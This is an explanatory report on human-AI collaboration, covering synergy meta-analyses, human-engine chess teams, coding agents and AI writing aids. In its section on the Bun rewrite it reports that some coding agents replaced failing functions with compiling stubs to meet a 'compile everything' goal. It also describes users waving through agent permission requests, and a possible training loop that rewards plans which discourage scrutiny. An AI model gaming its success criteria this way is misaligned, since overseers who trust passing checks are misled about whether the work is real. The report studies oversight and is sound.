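Synergy was g = 0.12 where people got feedback and −0.17 where they did not, though neither figure is reliably different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was wider, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations without feedback may do harm because they persuade people whether or not the AI is right. *Adaptive Complementarity* mentions research in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations without making them better at telling good ones from bad. If the AI is better than the person, agreeing with it more often still gives better results than the person working alone. That would fit the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that explanations were associated with greater augmentation.

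The objection is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with data on individual cases, they found that people learned to agree more with a better AI, as long as there were useful signals to learn from. That would bring a team up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people would have to learn which of its answers are wrong, which is harder when errors are rare. Outside the laboratory, feedback is also often late or unreliable.

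This kind of learning is hard to recognise in hospital data. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, in which case they were overturning fewer correct answers, or they may have become more inclined to defer, in which case they were also catching fewer false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit either explanation. Patients' death rates stayed about the same.

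### Giving the human and the AI different parts of the task

In more than 95% of the cases in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. If people instead handled only the parts of a task they do better than the AI, they would have few chances to overturn its correct answers. This would lower w in the inequality without lowering c.

*AutoAnalysis* supports this idea, finding that augmentation and synergy were both greater when the human and the AI handled different subtasks. This is perhaps its most useful finding for people who work with agents, since they divide the work rather than both answering the same question. The finding is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and even a modest correction would make the synergy result (p = 0.031) nonsignificant.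 The experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Someone still has to know how to divide the work between people and the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested several methods of human-AI collaboration on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. The simplest method sent a question to people when the AI reported low confidence. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have added more than about nine points. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

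Xu and colleagues also had the AI break difficult questions into subtasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and didn't change on deception detection. In the deception task, the AI had to judge whether another AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but it split the task by the conversation's topic, such as gardening. No subtask covered whether the other system was being deceptive, so nobody was asked to consider it. Choosing the subtasks is part of specifying the work, and here the AI chose them badly. The participants were members of the public and the AI was GPT-5-mini, so specialists or a stronger model might have done better.

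*Beyond AI advice* proposes another option, in which a person and an AI system judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The second person was worse than advised people at rejecting the AI's errors, but errors were less common. On these averages, the number of AI errors fixed would nearly equal the number of correct AI answers overturned, so the procedure would be about as accurate as the AI alone. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

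### Overriding the AI and choosing the goal

People often make the result worse when they overrule an AI system that is better than they are at the task. They can avoid this if they have relevant information that the system lacks, or if they can tell which of its answers are wrong, but most people in these experiments couldn't identify the wrong answers well enough.

These experiments don't show that people should stop choosing the goal. The researchers had already decided what the question was and what would count as a good answer, and the participants could only try to reach it. The AI's error rate has no meaning until someone has made those decisions. So when Vaccaro and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it would have been better to use a human or an AI alone, they limited that conclusion to the performance measures that researchers had chosen to study.

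The override arithmetic also weights all mistakes equally, though some may do more harm than others. With the 99% accurate AI, the person in the table fixes 6 errors and spoils about 30 correct answers. The person still reduces total harm if an uncorrected AI error does more than five times as much harm as a spoiled answer. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. They add that people must actually be able to reduce the number of such errors.

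Goals also differ from answers because people are more likely to know something about them that the AI doesn't. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who weighs the evidence well can improve the result unless the AI already has all of that person's evidence. A radiologist may have little to add to an AI system's reading of a scan, but patients usually know more than the system about which risks they are willing to take. Their doctors can use that knowledge to decide how many false alarms to accept for each clot found, even if they never overrule a reading.

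## Chess teams of humans and engines since 1998

Chess shows more clearly than most work what a person adds to a machine's work, because the rules fix the goal and nobody disputes the result of a game. Once chess engines, the programs that play and analyse chess, became stronger than the best people, anyone who still improved an engine's play had to be contributing something it lacked.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the experiment that followed, called Advanced Chess, in which two grandmasters faced each other and each consulted a computer. The aim was for people and machines to play as partners and produce "the highest level of chess ever played". Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew the first match 3–3 in León, Spain, in 1998, and Kasparov won a fast play-off without computers.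 A year later, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format, The Independent reported.

Unlike either match, the freestyle tournaments pitted teams against engines playing alone, because anyone could enter with any kind of help. The first of a series known as PAL/CSS took place online in 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes how two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of their opponents. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would almost never win a game. In the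 final they beat a team of two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, by 2.5 to 1.5.

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose the openings themselves. For one game of the final, they picked a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games and followed it to a strong move he had found in a correspondence game months earlier. After the opening, they usually narrowed the choice to three moves or fewer, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. They each explored different moves, then compared the evaluations from two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew well how each engine tended to evaluate positions. They also tried to overcome the "horizon effect", an engine's failure to detect anything just beyond the depth of its search.

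They sometimes overruled the engines. At one point in that game, nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen instead to force their opponent to displace his own. When their opponent went from replying instantly to taking two or three minutes a move, they concluded that he had not prepared for the line. In the terms used earlier, people and engines both generated moves, and people selected among them.

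This is the winners' own account of one event, and it can't show which of their choices mattered. They admitted that in very complex positions they often ran out of time before reaching a clear answer. Later tournaments also suggest that an engine playing without human help could compete with most teams. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first in a qualifying event with 112 participants in June 2007. It finished only sixth in the final about a week later. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the winner was Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, who played with his wife Iweta, an international master. In 2006, three copies of Rybka playing alone had reached the tie-breaks for the final, but none qualified.

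### Freestyle teams compared with engines alone

In the largest comparison, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance was a set of games by one entrant with at least 100 moves to analyse. Regan analysed the games with Stockfish 4, an engine released five years after the last tournament, and calculated how often the moves in each performance matched Stockfish's first choice and how much worse than that choice they were on average.

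If freestyle teams and engines had been equally good, each group would have taken about half of the top places. On move-matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They kept this lead when Regan added engine contests from the next five years. But on average error, they took slightly less than their share.

Regan traces the weaker result to one set of engine games, a series of long test matches. The engines in those matches had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The engines may have made smaller errors because they had longer to calculate. But the move-matching result may overstate the teams' strength. When several moves are equally good, choosing Stockfish's top choice gains nothing, and teams that consulted several engines would probably choose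 the consensus move more often. Regan had already dealt with a similar bias. An earlier version of the study used Rybka to judge the moves, although many of the teams had played with it. Regan's figures are good evidence that the best teams at least kept pace with engines in those years, and weaker evidence that they were ahead.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied which people do well with an engine. They followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament: conventional, "centaur", in which players could consult an engine, and engine, in which people chose and tuned an engine that played by itself. In conventional chess, a player rated about 180 points higher was 22 percentage points more likely to win a given game. In the other two formats, the player's rating made almost no difference. Draws rose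 from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Very bad moves were about a sixth as common in centaur games as in conventional ones.

Some people nevertheless did consistently better with engines than others. Their advantage was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well they played alone, which fits the victory of two amateurs in 2005. Directing an engine therefore seems to be a separate skill. Krakowski and colleagues compared players with one another, so their results don't show that people with this skill improved on an engine playing alone. The engine-only part of their main analysis also used just 122 games.

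### The advantage of having more time

In November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote *What are humans still good for?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, about how long human partners would go on being useful. Cowen listed four things they could do:

- steer the engine's search towards promising moves and away from hopeless ones
- notice where engines disagree and have them look more closely there
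- decide when a move deserves more time
- prepare a trap in an opening that the opponent's program is known to play

People need time to improve on an engine's moves. Cowen drew on a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, some of whom thought that people no longer added anything at 90 minutes per game but still did at a day per move. Around 2008, the best teams of humans and engines had been better than engines alone at 90 minutes. At a minute per game, people had been useless for years. With so little time, a person's changes to the engine's moves are close to random and spoil good moves more often than they fix bad ones.

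Cowen expected better engines to weaken most of these advantages. Disagreements between engines might remain useful, but people would have to search deeper to find them and would struggle more to decide which engine to trust, because the engines would no longer have obvious weaknesses. Eventually even the most talented human partner would add nothing or make the team play worse. Cowen presented this as a conjecture that needed systematic testing. The evidence for the role of time was mostly the opinion of experienced players.

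### Correspondence championships that end in draws

If more time helps the human partner, the advantage should last longest in correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a single move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its world championship finals take more than two years.

Jon Edwards, a retired university administrator from New Jersey, won the 32nd final, played from 2020 to 2022. The full table of results, reprinted in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), shows that the 17 finalists drew 119 of their 136 games. Thirteen of the 17 decisive games involved one player, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other finalists drew 116 of the 120 games they played against each other. Of the remaining four, one was decided when Edwards's opponent entered the wrong move, and another when the loser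 overlooked a checkmate in an even position. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted only one ordinary decisive game among the 120, and Edwards did not play in it.

Edwards's two wins were therefore against the player who forfeited and the player who made the clerical error. Edwards and three others finished with nine points each. The tie-break, which gives more credit for beating opponents who finish higher, put Edwards first by 68.25 to 68. If Edwards had drawn the game with the clerical error, the other three would have finished half a point ahead. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, concluded that technical issues decided the title more than pure skill did.

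In the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, nobody won a game through play on the board. The finalists drew 126 games, and the only 10 wins followed the sudden death of one of them, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, calls the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". The ten players credited with those wins shared the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov and finished half a point behind, although they had not lost a game either. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final and drawn all of them, according to Tani's 2026 report.

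### What Edwards says people contribute

Edwards disputes that engines do all the work, and calls computers "miserable planners" in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2022), an interview published just after the victory. Edwards's main example is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov that took Edwards thousands of hours. The pawns were locked in place, and Edwards wanted to force Osipov to push a particular pawn, which meant moving several pieces to new squares without allowing any counterplay. A player can claim a draw once 50 moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, so Edwards counted the moves on a whiteboard. Osipov pushed the pawn after 38 moves.

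Edwards reports that during this stretch the engines gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation, which left no basis for choosing between them. Edwards worked out where each piece should go and used the engines to check whether the resulting positions would be winning. This is a clear case of a person setting an intermediate goal for a machine. The game still ended in a draw. Edwards concluded that finishing the plan, which required forcing the pawn further, would take more than 50 moves. The engines had rated the position as only slightly better for Edwards, which is compatible with a draw.

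An earlier game is better evidence because Edwards won it. Before his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards prepared a bishop move that engines kept rating for days as losing a piece. When he gave them the position four moves later, after a bishop sacrifice, they evaluated it as winning. Edwards had found the idea and the engines confirmed it. Lobanov, who often played the same opening with an engine's help, had missed it.

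This advantage may already be disappearing. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards presents the win over Lobanov as typical of the time before neural-network engines, which learn to evaluate positions from many examples. With these engines "everything has changed", and strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards thought people's main remaining hope might be long manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, as in the game against Osipov, and expected other professions to come under similar pressure within a decade. Edwards had reason to defend the importance of the human player, so the warning deserves more weight than the praise of human planning. It is still one player's judgment, and according to a summary of Edwards's interview on the podcast Back in America, neural engines miss this kind of patient manoeuvring too.

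Much of what people visibly did in these finals made their results worse. They entered a wrong move, missed a checkmate and abandoned games. Edwards also warns players against choosing a favourite opening that engines rate as inferior, and says that wins were possible in the earlier rounds because opponents made such choices. Playing Black in the final, Edwards aimed for quick draws and in several games let the computer find them.

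### Whether an unattended engine would do as well

All these draws show that no finalist could add enough to beat other finalists who also had strong engines and plenty of time. They don't show that the human players have become superfluous. No unattended engine took part, so there is no direct evidence of how one would have done. Sceptics say that anyone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with these players. Edwards replies "let them prove it" and attributes the draws to the players' enormous investment of time and their skill in working with engines. The crosstable fits both explanations equally well.

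Chess probably has a ceiling. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the nineteenth century that experts agreed a properly played game should end in a draw. Nobody has proved this, and Kasparov thinks chess is far too complex for anyone to solve with foreseeable technology. If Steinitz was right, a perfect player can only draw with an opponent good enough not to lose, so two players of different strength can have identical records.

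If an unattended engine drew 199 of every 200 games against these finalists and lost the other, it would still have about a 92% chance of getting through a 16-game final without a loss. In that case, nobody could tell from the table that it was weaker. The results also wouldn't reveal a small harm from human interference, such as people occasionally replacing a better move with a slightly worse one that still held the draw.

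A trial could settle the matter if it gave both sides the same engines, the same hardware and the same time per move. On one side, the engine would play its first choice under a rule fixed in advance, with a clerk to enter the moves. On the other, an experienced correspondence player would be free to compare engines, redirect the search and overrule the result. Equal hardware matters because Edwards blames Russia's poor showing in the correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. (Osipov, who is Russian, still tied for first on points in the 32nd final.)

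The trial would also have to avoid a ceiling effect. From the normal starting position, if the engine's true loss rate were one in 200 games, the trial would need about 600 games for a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between engines, avoids this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. A trial could do the same and have each side play every position once as White and once as Black. Fixed positions would prevent people from choosing the opening, a skill they claim, so some games would have to leave that choice open.

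People would still be adding value if the human side scored more points, and making the play worse if it scored fewer. Equal scores would be informative only if many games had been decisive. It would also help to add a third side, a simple script that compares several engines and searches longer where they disagree. If the script did as well as the expert, the expert's contribution would be a procedure that a machine could take over.

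Edwards's claim about planning would be much easier to check. Someone could give a current engine the position from the Osipov game just before the long manoeuvre and let it play on against another engine. If it repeatedly forced the pawn forward within 50 moves, people would no longer be needed for that kind of plan. If it moved its pieces back and forth until the game was drawn, that would support Edwards's claim, at least about positions of this kind.

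### People as players and rule-makers

People still influence these games, whatever such a trial found about the value they add. Edwards chose an unusual opening to keep the pieces on the board and avoid the standard drawing lines. A different choice would have produced a different game, even if that one had ended in a draw too.

People also decide what kind of contest to hold. The Correspondence Chess League of America runs separate events with and without engines and checks the engine-free ones for cheating. In 2023 the ICCF considered a new tie-break rule that might encourage more competitive play. When the games in the 33rd final didn't produce a winner, the ICCF awarded the title to ten human players.

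The evidence on whether people still want to play is mixed. The 34th final began with 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 who had qualified and were willing to take part. But entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

The human players' place in the game doesn't depend on improving the moves. Edwards describes correspondence chess at this level as expensive, impossible to combine with a job and without any prospect of meaningful pay. Since nobody pays the players for better chess, leaving them out wouldn't save anyone money.

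## Programming with agents that write most of the code

Unlike correspondence chess, programming is paid work, so employers save money if they can do it without people. Someone also has to decide what a program should do, whereas the rules of chess fix the goal. People use agents for programming more than for anything else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API.

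### From completing a line to submitting a change

The first widely used AI coding tools, from about 2021, suggested the next line or few lines while a programmer typed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the later steps inside the company. From 2023 its engineers asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into their own files. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and agents can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. At each step the programmer made fewer of the decisions:

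| | What the AI does | What the programmer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Suggests the next line or few lines | The design and almost every line, including whether to accept each suggestion |
| Chatbot | Writes a short piece of code on request | What to ask for, which pieces to use, how they fit together and how to test them |
| Coding agent | Plans a change and edits several files | The task, the plan, whether each action may go ahead, and whether to accept the result |
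| Autonomous agents | Write, run, test and submit changes, and give work to other agents | The goal, the criteria, the rules, and when to step in |

With line completion, a programmer sees every mistake when accepting it. A programmer who gives an agent a task in the morning and gets a finished change in the afternoon sees the result of hundreds of choices but few of the choices themselves. They may still have a lot of influence, but they have much more to check.

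### Checking the Bun rewrite

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated the whole program into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The job took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at list prices, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

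Nobody could have checked the result by reading it in that time. The change added 1,009,272 lines. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, which is an assumed rate, reading them would take about 315 eight-hour days. Someone who read four times as fast would still need 79. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of output would have taken more than three hours to read at the assumed rate.

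Sumner relied mainly on other checks. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner did not delete or skip any tests, and confirmed that they were running before accepting the change. Reviewers could also compare the new version with the old one and look for places where the two would behave differently, because the agents had translated the program file by file and kept its structure.

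The reviewers were mostly copies of Claude too. At least two examined each piece of work, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. They did not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions that had produced the code and let the agents fix the code.

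One of these corrections concerned what counted as success. Sumner had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile. When functions caused errors, some agents replaced them with stubs, which compile but don't do what the original functions did. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

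Sumner therefore directed the project through a few large decisions and many adjustments to the process. Sumner chose Rust and a literal translation over a redesign, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and decided when the new version was good enough to accept. But most of the detailed direction was already in the tests and the old program, which recorded years of decisions about what Bun should do. This makes the rewrite an unusually favourable case, since a team building a new product has no old version to compare it with. If agents also write the tests, as they did in the OpenAI project, the tests may repeat the agents' misunderstanding of what the team wanted.

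Even in this case, 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) got past the tests and the reviewers. Bun's developers have since fixed them all. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, with a comment calling it a "stand-in". It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. A person who read that line would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. Still, 19 is a small number for a change of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and few people could have supervised it so well.

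### Who makes the decisions

Most programmers work with agents on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, with about eight where users kept control of execution and about 16 where Claude did most of the planning.

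However, people who delegate more don't always steer less. Users who seemed expert in the subject of their task got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each prompt, while novices got about five actions and 600 words. Claude could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or better. A programming background mattered less than knowledge of the subject, with people in software jobs succeeding in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The study also left out sessions with no person in the conversation, where people presumably decide less.

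As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. In their first 50 sessions, people let Claude Code act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by their 750th session they did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the work and step in when it matters. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. But interruption rates don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed. On the public interface, 67% of actions in the most complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks.

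Anthropic's engineers delegate more to AI than most engineers do. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the increase in merged code overstates the gain in productivity, but it does show how much there is to review. If engineers used to spend a quarter of their time reviewing and now spend all of it, they have four times as many hours to review eight times as much code. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, all of which human engineers had missed. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

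Some researchers think close human checking is still necessary. One of them, Yang, told Der Spiegel (2026) shortly before joining OpenAI that people still decide which code AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at evaluating its own results. According to the magazine, Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line. That is hard to reconcile with the amount of code they merge, unless they check some of it much more lightly.

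Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that "humans remain involved". The 88% is a generous measure of steering because it counts changes where a human corrected one line as well as changes that a human designed. About one change in eight went through without a human steering or contributing.

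### Whether agents make developers faster

The most careful evidence on speed comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but the tools they used are now obsolete. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result is reliably different from zero, as the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

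METR believes both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, presumably those where AI would have helped most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task had taken. METR's best guess in February 2026 was that AI sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but METR could not tell by how much.

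The refusals also raise the question of whether the developers kept their skills. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who dislike walking can still walk, so the refusals don't show that the developers had lost any ability. But if they won't work without AI even for pay, it is difficult to find out whether they still can.

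### How approval becomes routine

People who click through permission requests may be responding sensibly to what they have seen so far. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and each took 20 seconds to read properly, a careful user would spend about five and a half hours reading for every danger they found. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the usual outcome "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

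Many users were already bypassing permission requests before Anthropic made automated checks the default. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules to approve certain commands, and almost all of them had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Approving commands at this stage gives people formal authority but very little real authority. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the dangerous commands from its experiment, most of which the paid testers had approved, and it blocked 89.0% of them. The testers had blocked only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product on obvious dangers, and subtler ones might give a different result. In real sessions that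 its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was also more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%). But users chose the mode themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A user who stops approving individual actions therefore seems to give up very little control over safety. But the automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so an agent that built the wrong feature without taking any such action would pass. To keep control over what the agent builds, the user needs to review something else, such as the plan, the tests or the finished program.

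### The argument that agents push overseers out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers design agents makes good oversight nearly impossible. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They must judge each action, foresee its consequences and remember where it fits in a long plan, while the agent produces reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

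They expect the problem to get worse with use. People who rarely need to intervene lose track of the state of the work and eventually lose the skill to intervene. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* similarly wrote that, on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

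Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users could make future agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents by whether users approve of their work. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour plans that discourage scrutiny, and the next overseer will look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, without direct evidence that it has happened. Developers could prevent it by checking approvals against a separate measure of whether the work was right.

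Their proposals are for the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them:

- ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption that an approval rests on
- save approval for actions that need human judgement, and show related changes together
- plant known errors to see whether users catch them, and watch for reviews that get no longer as the work gets more complex
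- have people regularly do the underlying task without AI
- schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and share long jobs among several overseers
- give the job of overseer to someone competent who doesn't benefit from approval, and drop targets for the volume of output

Planting errors looks promising, since Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in effect did this and exposed a failure that approval rates alone could not. Breaks may help less, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Asking for approval only on important decisions fits the evidence better, since users reject far more plans than individual actions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike tools that make them think harder.

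Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a long plan. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They also doubt that better alignment, meaning AI systems that more reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has shown that it will, and different users can want incompatible things from the same system.

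Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues agree that approving every action doesn't work, but they disagree about what happens to people who stop. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users learn when to step in, while Mitchell and colleagues expect people to get worse at it. A study could test this by planting errors in the same developers' work over many months and checking whether they catch more or fewer as time passes.

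### The comparison with compilers

Programmers have handed over some of their work before. They wrote machine code by hand until compilers began to generate it from more readable languages. Few programmers now look at what a compiler produces, and hardly anyone thinks they have lost control of their programs as a result. They make their decisions at a higher level. By this argument, someone who writes specifications and tests for an agent has moved up another level and is still directing the work.

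The Bun rewrite supports this view in one respect. Agents replaced all of the Zig code, and users of the new version barely noticed. The developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded that Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two and that "Rust is expendable". If a team can replace the code and keep the product, the design and the tests must define most of the product, and the people who decide those decide what the program does. People outside software also do almost as well with coding agents as professional programmers, which fits this view.

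The comparison with a compiler holds best where the specification covers everything that matters and someone other than the agent can test whether the program meets it. The definition of a programming language fixes what a program means, and a compiler is supposed to preserve that meaning for every possible input. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, which is how 19 regressions got past more than a million checks. A request in ordinary English leaves even more unspecified, and the agent decides the rest itself. A compiler also reports an error when a function is faulty, whereas some of Sumner's agents replaced such functions with stubs.

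Compilers are also consistent, and their mistakes are rare enough that programmers could forget machine code. Agents can give different answers to the same instruction, and people still have to go back to the code because agents make mistakes. Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that Bun's developers could still understand and maintain the code. Years of working on Bun, including a first version written without AI, helped Sumner recognize when the agents took shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on agents from the start may never acquire that kind of knowledge.

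## Writing with AI suggestions

Programmers can run tests on an agent's work, but someone writing an opinion essay can only compare the text with what they think. If the AI's suggestions also change what the writer thinks, that comparison is no longer an independent check.

AI can influence a text's topic (including which aspects of a subject the writer takes up), its claims and its wording. For example, someone discussing whether social media is good for society might take up loneliness, claim that social media makes it worse, and tell a story about a friend. The φ measure combines all three into one number, but a writer can lose control of one and keep the others.

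### How a suggestion acts on a writer

Autocomplete tools show text at the cursor when the writer pauses. People often pause to work out what to say next, so the suggestion arrives before they have formed their own sentence. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used such a tool to write a short post about social media, and replayed each person's session on screen. One participant recalled the moment a suggestion appeared: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

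Participants then tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. Answering that question takes less effort than composing a sentence, and it is easy to say yes. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a suggestion, people often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but they usually kept the idea. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote, because some participants argued against points they would not otherwise have raised.

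The accepted text may then affect what the writer believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues point to self-perception theory in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). According to this theory, people without a firm opinion infer one partly from their own behaviour, so someone who has just posted a paragraph against social media may conclude that they oppose it.

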